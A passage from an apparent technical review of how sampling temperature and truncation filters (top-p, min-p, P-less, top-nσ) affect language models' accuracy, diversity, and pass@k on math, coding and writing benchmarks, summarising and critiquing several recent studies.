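(N / V^L) × exp(ZL / T)

where N is the number of valid texts, V the size of the vocabulary, L the length of the text in tokens, and Z the largest gap between two logits. The limit for recall is the same expression divided by λ. It follows from the fact that no single token can have a probability above exp(Z/T)/V. As T grows, this ceiling falls toward 1/V, the probability of picking a token blindly, and almost no string of blindly picked tokens is valid text.

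The bound explains the effects of extreme temperatures better than those of ordinary ones. For one routine step in the earlier example, the bound drops below 1 only at about T = 2, when half of all steps already go wrong.

A second, artificial case is more informative. The model matches the reference everywhere except at two positions. At the first, as at the rare opening, it gives some valid tokens too little probability. At the second, as at a routine step, it gives a little probability to invalid tokens. The coverage of the neglected texts depends on the probability of the neglected tokens at the first position multiplied by the probability of a valid token at the second. A higher temperature increases the probability of the neglected tokens but decreases the probability of a valid token at the second position. The probability of an invalid token there follows the same formula as the errors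 in the earlier example, with n now the number of invalid tokens per valid token.

As temperature increases, recall typically rises to a peak and then declines. Verine and colleagues prove that it must eventually decline if valid tokens make up a tiny part of the vocabulary, or if the model already approximates the reference well. A good model has little missing variety to recover, so the added errors soon outweigh the added coverage.

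To check that valid tokens are sparse, they counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of an instruction-tuned Llama model's next-token probability. They took the least certain position in each example and averaged over examples. The result was 0.03% of the vocabulary for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and 3.9% for WritingPrompts, a set of story ideas. Covering 99% took 8% and 25%, respectively. These figures measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are, not how many continuations are valid. If finetuning has reduced the model's variety, the method makes valid text look sparser than it is.

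### Temperature tests on code, arithmetic and stories

The clearest test of the theory used a task with a known reference distribution. Verine and colleagues trained a very small transformer to write two two-digit numbers and their product modulo 97 (the remainder after division by 97). The model could choose any two numbers, but only one result was correct for each pair. The researchers made some first digits rare in the training data. As the temperature rose, recall improved at first, because the model produced more of the rare numbers, and then fell to zero.

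High temperatures helped less on more realistic tasks. The tests used 165 problems from CodeContests and Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled at temperatures from 0.2 to 2, before and after reinforcement learning on feedback from running the code. Precision was measured as pass@1, and recall as the difference between pass@100 and pass@1. Lower temperatures raised precision in every model except the smaller one after reinforcement learning, whose precision did not change with temperature. Raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all, and raising it further reduced recall.

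This measure of recall is questionable, because it rises whenever pass@1 falls and pass@100 stays the same. It should therefore overstate the benefit of high temperatures, which makes the lack of a clear gain on CodeContests more convincing. The problem shows up in another of their experiments, on short Python programs for mathematical questions (MathQA-Python). When the temperature of an Olmo model with 1 billion parameters was raised from T = 1 to T = 1.6, recall rose from 37% to 47%, while precision fell from 42% to 20%. The sum of the two is pass@100, which fell from about 79% to 67%, so the model solved fewer problems even with 100 attempts, despite its higher recall. The figures come from separate tables that differ by about 5 points on another model's pass@100 at a single setting, but the 12-point drop is more than twice as large.

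No program can check the stories written for WritingPrompts, so Verine and colleagues instead compared embeddings of 2,000 generated stories with embeddings of human ones. Precision was the share of generated stories that fell close to human stories, and recall was based on how many human stories fell close to generated ones. At T = 1, the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model had a precision of 81% but a recall of only 9%, which left plenty of room for more variety. As the temperature rose to as high as 1.8, recall again improved little or not at all before it fell.

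They also tried top-p at T = 1, which lowered recall from 8.6% to 5.8% with p = 0.9 and to 0.1% with p = 0.5. With p = 0.9, precision also fell, from 85% to 81%, although they write that top-p trades recall for precision. They conclude more broadly that developers should train a model for high recall and then lower the temperature when they need precision. They propose new training losses for this purpose.

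### Chat formatting and temperature

The effect of a higher temperature also depends on the prompt's format. Chat models normally receive an instruction inside a template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared this template with the bare instruction in five instruction-tuned models in *The Price of Format*. When they requested 1,024 random news headlines, the bare instruction produced a mix of topics such as sports, health and politics, while the template produced mostly science news. For short stories by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

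Raising the temperature increased diversity in both formats, but much less with the template, probably because the template makes the model more certain. Next-token entropy over the first 50 tokens was lower with the template, and when the gaps between logits are larger, it takes a higher temperature to flatten the distribution to the same degree. Yun and colleagues measured only variety in this test, not whether the additional outputs made sense.

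A 3-billion-parameter model finetuned with the template solved 39% of GSM8K problems when prompted with it and 24% without it. Removing the template also led to worse answers to general questions, even when a reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses.

### Invalid answers before full variety

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured validity and diversity together in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They found that valid tokens don't reliably rank above invalid ones, and that the model spreads its probability very unevenly even among the valid ones.

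To examine the ranking, they forced a model to use a particular token, let it complete the text greedily, and asked another model to judge the result. The judge agreed with human labels 81% of the time. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B began a story with "In". The top-ranked next token, "2045", led to a good story, and so did "Eco-Station" at rank 10,002 and "Darth" at rank 35,007. But the token at rank 508 was a Chinese word that spoiled the English sentence. If the temperature were high enough to make "Eco-Station" likely, thousands of bad tokens would become likely too.

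They then estimated how much this mixing reduces variety. For the first two tokens of an answer, they sampled only from tokens that the judge had found valid, then let the model continue normally. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40. Ordinary temperature sampling reached at most 0.25 at settings that kept at least 80% of the answers valid. Results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that the model could still write quite different answers that temperature alone rarely produced.

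Even if a model ranked every valid token above every invalid one, uneven probabilities would limit how much a higher temperature could help. Suppose a model has to write random digits, and the ten digits are its ten most likely tokens. If each token is 63% as likely as the one ranked just above it, the model has a 1% chance of writing something other than a digit. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes each token 79% as likely as the one above it.

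| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an invalid token at each step | 1% | 10% |
| Effective number of digits (out of 10) | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Chance that a four-digit string is valid | 96% | 66% |
| Effective number of valid strings (out of 10,000) | about 1,000 | about 4,600 |

The effective number here is the exponential of the entropy among valid outputs. Even when a third of the strings are invalid, the model covers less than half of the possibilities. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage compounds with length when probabilities fall off this way. As the required validity approaches 100%, the model can effectively cover at most about 1/2^m of the valid outputs, where m is the number of steps with more than one valid choice.

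They tested the prediction by asking Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for strings of random digits. Because every valid string was known, they could calculate its exact probability at each temperature instead of relying on samples or a judge. The trade-off between validity and diversity worsened as the strings grew from two digits to four, and worsened further when the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum.

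Similarly, when a model was asked for a random US state, raising the temperature moved substantial probability to invalid answers before the states became about equally likely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did rank valid tokens above invalid ones here. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues kept only as many top-ranked tokens at each step as there were valid ones, the model could reach full validity and full diversity. But ordinary users don't know how many tokens are valid at each step, and in most tasks nobody does.

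Naming states and writing digits are much simpler than reasoning, and a model can recover from an odd word in a chain of reasoning. The experiments also don't establish how much of the problem comes from finetuning. The closest evidence on reasoning is a single programming task from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. When the programs were ranked by probability, correct and incorrect ones were mixed throughout, and a few correct programs accounted for most of the total probability of the correct ones.

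## Does a higher temperature lower accuracy, and can filtering out unlikely tokens prevent it?

Between 0 and 1, temperature usually affects the accuracy of single answers by only a few percentage points. Above 1, many models start producing gibberish. Filtering out unlikely tokens can keep answers accurate even at a temperature of 2, but the strictest filters leave only one token to choose from at about half or more of all steps, which removes much of the randomness that a higher temperature adds.

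### Temperatures from 0 to 1

In 2024, Renze and Guven gave multiple-choice problems to nine language models, using five styles of prompt. They found no significant difference in accuracy across temperatures from 0 to 1, according to Salah and Muneer's summary in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). None of the nine was a reasoning model.

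A larger test on newer models had a similar result. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models 1,094 factual questions on which published sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth. The share of questions for which a model gave every documented answer differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between T = 0 and T = 1. With so many questions, a large effect on this task is unlikely. But the task mainly tests memory, so the result is weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning. The recommended settings for three of the four models also filter out unlikely tokens, which would have limited the effect of the higher temperature.

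Salah and Muneer tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level math problems. They used two prompts, each with and without extended reasoning, which gave 156 answers per temperature. The model got 49 right at T = 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at T = 1. They recommend moderate temperatures based on this peak, but they collected only one answer per problem in each configuration, and the difference between 50 and 46 correct answers could easily be due to chance.

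The drop at T = 1 also came entirely from answers without extended reasoning, where the number correct fell from 7 of 78 to 3. With reasoning, the number correct was 42, 44, 43 and 43 at the four temperatures. Salah and Muneer stress that reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6 at T = 0 and by 14 at T = 1. The rise from 6 to 14 is almost entirely due to four fewer correct answers without reasoning.

### Loops at a temperature of 0

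A temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) can trap a model in a loop while it reasons. Repeating a passage tends to make another repetition more likely, and greedy decoding never picks a less likely token that might break the loop.

Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, observed this in a publicly available version of Qwen3-32B that stores each weight in about 2 bits instead of 16. On MATH-500, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of looping answers from 28.8% to 18.0%, raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, and shortened the average chain by more than a quarter. The compressed 8-billion-parameter model looped in over 90% of its answers at both temperatures, and its accuracy stayed near 17%. Some randomness evidently helps a model that loops occasionally, but not one that loops almost every time.

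Uncompressed models can loop too. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested six reasoning models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on recent problems from AIME and HMMT, another high-school competition. The models solved 30.6% with greedy decoding and 42.4% when sampling at T = 0.6 with a common filter. On this benchmark and a similar one, 50% to 61% of the reasoning chains from greedy decoding ended in a loop. DeepSeek recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for its R1 reasoning model partly to prevent endless repetition.

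### Collapse above a temperature of 1

Higher temperatures affect some models far more than others. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions six of them answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. These runs used no filter.

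| Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 39.3 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 |

Six of the 13 models lost between 17 and 38 points of accuracy from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. La Rosa writes that every model except Llama-3.1-8B kept its accuracy at T = 1, but in this run Hermes-3 lost slightly more than Llama did. In a second run, Hermes-3 scored 42.7% at both temperatures. Each figure comes from three answers to each of 50 questions, so small differences are uncertain, but the largest drops are much too big to be chance.

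The fragile models mostly failed to finish their answers, and the share of completed but wrong answers didn't rise. A typical failed answer began sensibly, then lost coherence and continued as unrelated words until the length limit. At T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B stated a final answer in the requested form only 13% of the time. When it did, it was right 79% of the time, the same as greedy decoding on those questions.

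Errors accumulate over a chain of reasoning, so longer answers should break down at lower temperatures. Answers on MMLU-Pro were about twice as long as those on GSM8K, and accuracy collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro. At T = 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the seven sturdier models, lost 40 points on MMLU-Pro and 24 on GSM8K. At T = 2, it solved almost nothing on either benchmark.

Finetuning can change how much accuracy a model loses at higher temperatures. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were finetuned differently from the same base model, and Hermes lost only half as many points as Llama between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. A model that finetuning has made more certain might stay accurate at higher temperatures. La Rosa tested neither the base model nor a series of checkpoints, so the comparison doesn't show whether diversity collapse has this effect.

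### Five filters on one small distribution

Truncation samplers discard unlikely tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 64%, B 25%, C 4%, and each of 28 other tokens 0.25%. At T = 2, these probabilities become 27.6%, 17.2%, 6.9% and 1.7%, and the 28 unlikely tokens together grow from 7% to 48%. The table shows how many of the 31 tokens each of five common truncation samplers keeps when applied after the temperature.

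| Filter | Tokens it keeps | Kept at T = 1 | Kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | The 3 most likely | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | The fewest that together reach 90% | 3 | 26 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | Those at least 10% as likely as the top token | 2 | 3 |
| P-less | Those at least as likely as the sum of all squared probabilities | 1 | 2 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | Those with a logit within one standard deviation of the highest | 2 | 2 |

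Top-p is the filter most sensitive to temperature. When a higher temperature lowers the likely tokens' combined probability below 90%, top-p adds unlikely tokens to reach that threshold. Min-p compares each token's probability only with that of the most likely token, so the set of tokens it keeps grows more slowly as temperature rises.

In *p-less Sampling*, Tan, Wu and Howard (2025) designed P-less to have no setting that users must tune. They treat the model's probabilities as the best available estimate of which token is right. The sum of the squared probabilities is then the chance that a random draw is right, and P-less keeps only tokens that are at least that likely. In the example, this threshold is 47% at T = 1, which only A meets, and 12% at T = 2, which B meets as well. The tokens P-less keeps can therefore change with temperature, although La Rosa describes them as the same at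 every temperature.

Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by T shrinks the gaps between them and their standard deviation by the same factor. In the example, the standard deviation at T = 1 is 1.32, so top-nσ keeps B, whose logit is 0.94 below A's, and removes C, whose logit is 2.77 below. A higher temperature then only shifts probability from A to B, whose share rises from 28% at T = 1 to 38% at T = 2. The model never samples C, even if C would start a good method.

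### Temperature before or after the filter

Programs for running open models differ in whether they apply temperature before or after the filter. Three widely used ones, Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang, apply it first. Another, llama.cpp, applies it last by default, so the filter acts on the original probabilities and keeps the same tokens at any temperature. In the example, top-p at T = 2 would then keep 3 tokens rather than 26.

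Whether temperature is applied before or after the filter makes little difference at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa found that the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at T = 0.7 and T = 1 in the seven models of the main experiment. But at T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B with top-p scored 16.0% on MMLU-Pro with temperature first and 37.5% with temperature last.

Roush and colleagues compared applying temperature before and after filtering on long pieces of fiction, which a judge model scored from 1 to 10. With min-p at T = 2, the score was 2.6 with temperature first and 4.6 with temperature last, and the latter matched the score at T = 1. With top-p, the score rose only from 1.0 to 2.7. Top-p already keeps many unlikely tokens at T = 1 whenever the model is uncertain, and a high temperature makes those tokens more likely even if their number stays fixed. Applying temperature last also helped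 on tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as turning a web page into a table, where min-p's score at T = 2 rose from 15% to 25%.

Applying temperature last can also make a rare method impossible to recover. In the earlier example, a model opens with one good method 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. At T = 1, the rare opening is about 1% as likely as the common one, so min-p with a threshold of 10% removes it, and raising the temperature afterward can't bring it back. Applying T = 2 before the filter makes the rare opening 10.05% as likely as the common one, which is just enough to pass, while the filter still removes the wrong tokens at the routine steps. So the order that best protects accuracy may not be the best for variety.

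P-less is stricter still. When only two tokens are possible, it removes the less likely one unless they are tied, because keeping a token with the smaller probability q requires q ≥ q² + (1 − q)², which holds only at q = 0.5. No finite temperature makes two unequal probabilities equal, so P-less could never restore the rare opening in this example.

### Reasoning and coding at high temperatures

Roush and colleagues ran the broadest test of filters at high temperatures, on 29 open-weight models with 1 to 122 billion parameters. Three of the researchers also helped create min-p, and Thoughtworks, the technology company where P-less was developed, funded the work. But top-nσ, which a different group developed, achieved most of the best results.

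The table gives the average accuracy of the six reasoning models on AIME and HMMT problems, in percent.

| Filter | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 42.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 36.0 |
| P-less | 31.2 | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 41.2 | 39.6 | 40.2 |

Top-p lost 15 points between T = 0.6 and T = 1.3, while top-nσ lost one. On a second set of problems and four models, top-p fell from 57.2% to 39.2%, while top-nσ went from 57.4% to 57.9%. Top-p at T = 0.6 still had the best score in the table. Top-nσ, a strict filter, prevented a loss at high temperature but didn't make the models more accurate than they were at a moderate temperature.

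P-less became more accurate as the temperature rose. At low temperatures it is almost the same as greedy decoding, and it scored 31.2% at T = 0.6, close to greedy decoding's 30.6%. It probably improved because its chains loop, as greedy decoding's do, until a higher temperature lets in a few more tokens. A filter can therefore lower accuracy by being too strict as well as by being too loose.

Filters made an even larger difference for coding agents, models that issue a long series of commands to fix a problem in a software project. Roush and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, where an issue is resolved if the repaired program passes its tests. These are the percentages of 100 issues that Qwen3.5-9B resolved.

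| Filter | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| P-less | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

A single stray character can make a command invalid. Across three Qwen3.5 models at T = 1.5, agents using top-p issued an average of 6.6 malformed commands per task, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. At T = 2, agents using top-p failed within a few steps, before the quality of their reasoning could matter. Two larger Qwen models also resolved none of 50 issues at T = 2 with top-p, but resolved 72% and 58% of them with top-nσ.

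The rise from 36% to 51% with top-nσ is weak evidence that a higher temperature improves coding, because the same model resolved 46% of 100 new issues at both T = 1 and T = 2. In the first test, more agents ran out of steps before submitting a solution at T = 1, so the extra randomness may have helped agents finish.

The choice of filter hardly mattered for Gemma-4-31B, which resolved between 49% and 55% of issues at T = 1.5 with every filter. In a separate writing test at that temperature, top-p kept only one token at the median step for this model, compared with tens of thousands for several others. Roush and colleagues suspect that a cap on the size of Gemma's logits keeps its distribution peaked, though they didn't test this. If Gemma still gives one token nearly all the probability at most steps, raising the temperature to 1.5 also adds less randomness than it would in another model.

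### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported in a 2025 conference paper that min-p improved the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it didn't support these claims.

Schaeffer and colleagues' first objection concerns a study in which people rated texts for quality and diversity. The original paper left out the ratings for sampling without a filter, which made up a third of the data. They compared min-p with top-p and with unfiltered sampling on both ratings at three temperatures, making 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five of these before they corrected for the number of tests, but in only one afterward. In that comparison, min-p scored higher than unfiltered sampling on quality at T = 3.

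They also tested min-p on GSM8K with nine open-weight models at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Trying more settings gives a sampler more chances of a lucky high score, so they compared each sampler's best results from the same number of settings. Min-p usually did no better than the other samplers. With a different prompt format, it did better for 2 of 12 models.

In response to the criticism, the revised min-p paper included the missing ratings and a second human study with a new task and new settings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p beat the alternatives only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. In the setting meant to give high diversity, for example, min-p had an advantage at T = 2, but people rated its stories lower for both quality and diversity than at T = 1. This is some evidence that readers don't find filtered text more varied at a higher temperature.

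The two sides partly address different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues compare each sampler at its best temperature, so their test can't detect an advantage that exists only at high temperatures. The results for reasoning models fit both positions. Min-p beat top-p by almost 9 points at T = 1.3, but top-p's best score at any temperature was slightly higher (42.4% versus 41.8%). La Rosa found the same pattern across several filters. No filter clearly helped at T = 0.7 or T = 1 in models that kept their accuracy without one. In models whose accuracy had collapsed at T = 1.3, the best filter restored it to within 6 points of its level at T = 0.7.

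A moderate temperature is therefore enough for someone who only wants one accurate answer. Filtering out unlikely tokens at a high temperature is useful only if the higher temperature has some other benefit, such as more varied answers.

### How much randomness remains after filtering

The results for top-nσ don't show such a benefit. Roush and colleagues counted the tokens that each filter kept while ten models wrote long stories. Top-nσ kept a median of one token per step at every temperature, and a median of two in a second experiment with eight models. P-less kept only one token at 93% of steps at T = 1. When only one token remains, its probability is 100%, so temperature has no effect.

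When Roush and colleagues removed these forced choices by making top-nσ always keep at least two tokens, the coding agents resolved only 22% of issues at T = 2, and malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per task. Much of top-nσ's accuracy at high temperatures therefore comes from steps where it leaves only one token, so temperature has no effect.

This isn't necessarily a defect, because most steps in a chain are routine. An ideal filter would leave only one token at those steps and several where methods diverge. Top-nσ might do this to some extent, since it admitted more than one token at nearly half of all steps at T = 1, but the extra tokens could be synonyms. Roush and colleagues measured accuracy, writing quality and repetition within a text, but neither they nor La Rosa measured how much answers to the same problem differed. Steady accuracy at T = 2 could therefore mean that the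 model found several good methods or that it kept using the same one.

Loosening P-less is unlikely to help much. Tan and colleagues propose a variant with a lower threshold for uses where diversity matters more than coherence. If L is the original threshold and V is the vocabulary size, the new threshold is L − (1 − L)/(V − 1). For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the reduction is always less than 0.00001, so it could change which tokens are kept only when the distribution is already almost flat or a token's probability falls almost exactly on the threshold.

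The number puzzle studied by Zhou and Li gives better evidence that a model can filter out unlikely tokens and still produce varied solutions. With min-p at T = 2, their late PPO model found about 80% more of the valid solutions than at its usual settings, but gave about a sixth fewer correct answers. Part of the gain came from dropping top-p rather than from raising the temperature, but min-p kept accuracy from collapsing without excluding the recovered solutions.

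## Does a higher temperature help when many answers are sampled?

A higher temperature can make it much more likely that at least one of many answers is correct, even if it makes each answer slightly less reliable. The gain is largest when a program can check the answers. Majority vote works best at a slightly lower temperature.

Suppose a collapsed model almost always solves one problem and almost never solves another, but at a higher temperature it solves the first 40% of the time and the second 30% of the time.

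| | Collapsed model | Same model at a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first problem | 100% | 40% |
| Success on the second problem | 0% | 30% |
| Average pass@1 | 50% | 35% |
| Average pass@10 | 50% | 98% |

With one attempt per problem, the higher temperature costs 15 points. With ten attempts and a reliable checker, it gains 48.

Majority voting also gets this gain if the wrong attempts are spread over many different answers. If they all give the same answer, a vote over many samples solves neither problem, while the collapsed model scores 50%.

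### A limit on pass@k from the spread of success rates

Dang and colleagues use a bound to explain why uneven success rates hurt pass@k. Let p be the success rate on a problem and E the average over all problems. Average pass@k is then 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]. For k of 2 or more, raising a number to the power k/2 is a convex operation, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ ( E[(1 − p)²] )^(k/2)

The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

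average pass@k ≤ 1 − ( (average error rate)² + variance of p )^(k/2)

Dang and colleagues call the average error rate the bias. Finetuning lowers the bias but pushes success rates toward 0 and 1, which raises their variance. A higher temperature raises the bias and lowers the variance.

Raising this upper limit doesn't guarantee a higher pass@k. In the example above, the limit at k = 10 is 96.9% for the collapsed model and 98.6% at the higher temperature, while the true values are 50% and 98.3%. A model with a higher limit can even have a lower pass@k. For example, a model that always solves seven of ten problems and never solves the other three has a limit of 99.8% but a pass@10 of 70%. For a model that solves every problem 40% of the time, both figures are 99.4%.

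The sum inside the bound equals one minus pass@2, so the bound contains no information about larger k beyond what pass@2 provides. A more dependable, related claim is that spreading values out around the same average never raises the average of a concave function (Jeong, 2026, *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*). Pass@k is a concave function of the success rate p, so if two models have the same pass@1, the one whose success rates are more spread out in this sense can't have the higher pass@k. But changing the temperature usually changes pass@1 too.

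### Temperature tests on a collapsed model

Dang and colleagues tested the trade-off on Gemma-2-2B as they finetuned it on grade-school word problems. They sampled every checkpoint at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. Higher temperatures raised pass@k, but no ordinary checkpoint reached the pass@k of a model made by averaging the weights of the last checkpoint with those of an early one.

At T = 1.5, the last checkpoint's success rates were less concentrated near 0 and 1, so their variance fell, but the average error rate rose. A min-p filter didn't remove this trade-off. At T = 1.6, pass@1 generally didn't exceed the best result at T = 1.0 at any threshold. Dang and colleagues suspect that every method of diversifying sampling has this trade-off, but their evidence supports this only for the small models and few common samplers they tested.

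They also estimated how much these samplers leave unused. The table shows the best results from any finetuning checkpoint, after a search over temperatures from 0.8 to 1.8 and several filter settings. The paper's main text attributes the first two columns to Gemma-2-2B, but its appendix attributes them to Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Sampling method | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
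| Min-p | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Ideal sampling | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Ideal sampling here means submitting the model's k most probable final answers. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second is right. Two ordinary samples include it only 51% of the time, because they often repeat an answer, while ideal sampling with k = 2 always includes it. If the third answer is right, two ordinary samples include it 36% of the time and ideal sampling never does. The method is ideal only if the model's more probable answers are also more likely to be right.

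It also assumes that someone knows the total probability of each final answer, summed over every reasoning chain that leads to it. Estimating those totals takes many samples, which defeats the purpose of choosing only two. The 19-point gap at pass@2 shows how much ordinary sampling loses by repeating answers, but no practical sampler could be expected to close it completely.

### Why the best temperature can depend on the number of attempts

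For a single problem, the best temperature is the same for one attempt as for a thousand, because pass@k always rises with p, the chance that one attempt is correct. Jeong credits this observation to Slocum and colleagues. Across a whole benchmark, the best temperature can depend on the number of attempts. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that one of their code models did best at about T = 0.2 for pass@1 and T = 0.8 for pass@100.

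The best temperature for a benchmark changes with the number of attempts because problems respond differently to temperature, and the number of attempts determines which problems affect the score most. A small increase in p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With one attempt, this factor is 1 for every problem. With ten, it is 0.02 for a problem solved half the time and 6.3 for one solved 5% of the time, so the same small increase in p raises pass@10 about 320 times as much on the harder problem.

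Jeong works through two benchmarks, each split into easy and hard problems, with temperature limited to between 0 and 1. In the first, half the problems are easy. As temperature rises from 0 to 1, success falls from 60% to 30% on the easy problems and rises from 25% to 40% on the hard ones. In the second, only a fifth of the problems are easy. Success falls from 70% to 10% on those and rises from 20% to 80% on the hard ones.

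| Attempts | Best T, first benchmark | Best T, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Very many | 0.78 | 0.42 |

In the second benchmark, the best temperature falls as the number of attempts increases. T = 1 is best for a single attempt because the model then solves most of the large group of hard problems. But at T = 1 the model solves the "easy" problems less often than the hard ones, so the easy problems matter most when it has more attempts. In both benchmarks, as attempts increase, the best temperature approaches the point where the two groups have equal success rates.

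Jeong proves that the best temperature can't fall as the number of attempts grows if two conditions hold. Raising the temperature must increase the success rate by a larger proportion on harder problems (or reduce it by a smaller one), and the benchmark's pass@k must have a single peak as temperature changes. Whether real models meet these conditions has to be tested by experiment.

### Four models at up to 38 temperatures

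The most thorough measurements come from *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026). They tested four finetuned models: GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B Instruct and two sizes of Qwen3 (0.6B and 8B). The benchmarks were MATH-500 for math, LiveCodeBench for programming, and Hi-ToM, a set of multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. For each question they usually drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, but for some of the harder programming questions they drew about 10,000 per temperature.

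The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench, in percent.

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 26.6 | 34.9 |
| 0.3 | 18.6 | 38.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.6 | 17.7 | 45.7 | 77.1 |
| 0.9 | 15.4 | 47.4 | 82.2 |
| 1.2 | 11.2 | 42.0 | 78.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 27.3 | 58.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the score by 3 points with one attempt but raises it by 21 points with 256 attempts. The single-attempt drop is even smaller for Qwen3-8B. Its pass@1 falls from 58.5% at T = 0.1 to 57.1% at T = 1.2, while its pass@16 rises from 67.4% to 79.9%. Because lucky guesses are so unlikely in programming, these gains are the clearest evidence so far that a higher temperature can recover correct answers that a finetuned model rarely gives at low temperatures.

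These percentages exclude questions that the model solved less than once in 1,000 attempts at its best temperature. For Mistral, 359 of the 975 programming questions remained. Over all 975, its pass@256 at T = 0.9 would be at least 30%, but probably far below 82%. The comparison between temperatures is still fair, since the questions were the same at every temperature.

Orly and colleagues report that a question's success rate almost always has a single peak as temperature changes. At T = 0 the model always gives the same answer, so it either always succeeds or always fails. If it always succeeds, a higher temperature can only hurt. If it always fails, it needs some randomness to succeed, but too much produces nonsense. This argument is plausible, and it is supported by the raw measurements, which they say rarely departed from the single-peak pattern by more than chance would explain. Their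 smooth curves are not further evidence, because the fitting procedure allows only one peak.

The best single temperature usually rose with the number of attempts.

| Model and benchmark | 1 attempt | 16 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, LiveCodeBench | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B, LiveCodeBench | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
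| Qwen3-0.6B, LiveCodeBench | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With 16 or more attempts, every temperature in the table is between 0.5 and 1.3. Two of the eight rows end at the same temperature they started at, which fits Jeong's point that the temperature doesn't have to rise.

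On Hi-ToM, the best temperatures were much higher, reaching 3.0 for Qwen3-8B. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because each question has 15 options and the researchers analyzed only questions that the models seldom got right. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 67% of the time, so a temperature that makes the model choose almost at random can look like an improvement.

### Mixing several temperatures

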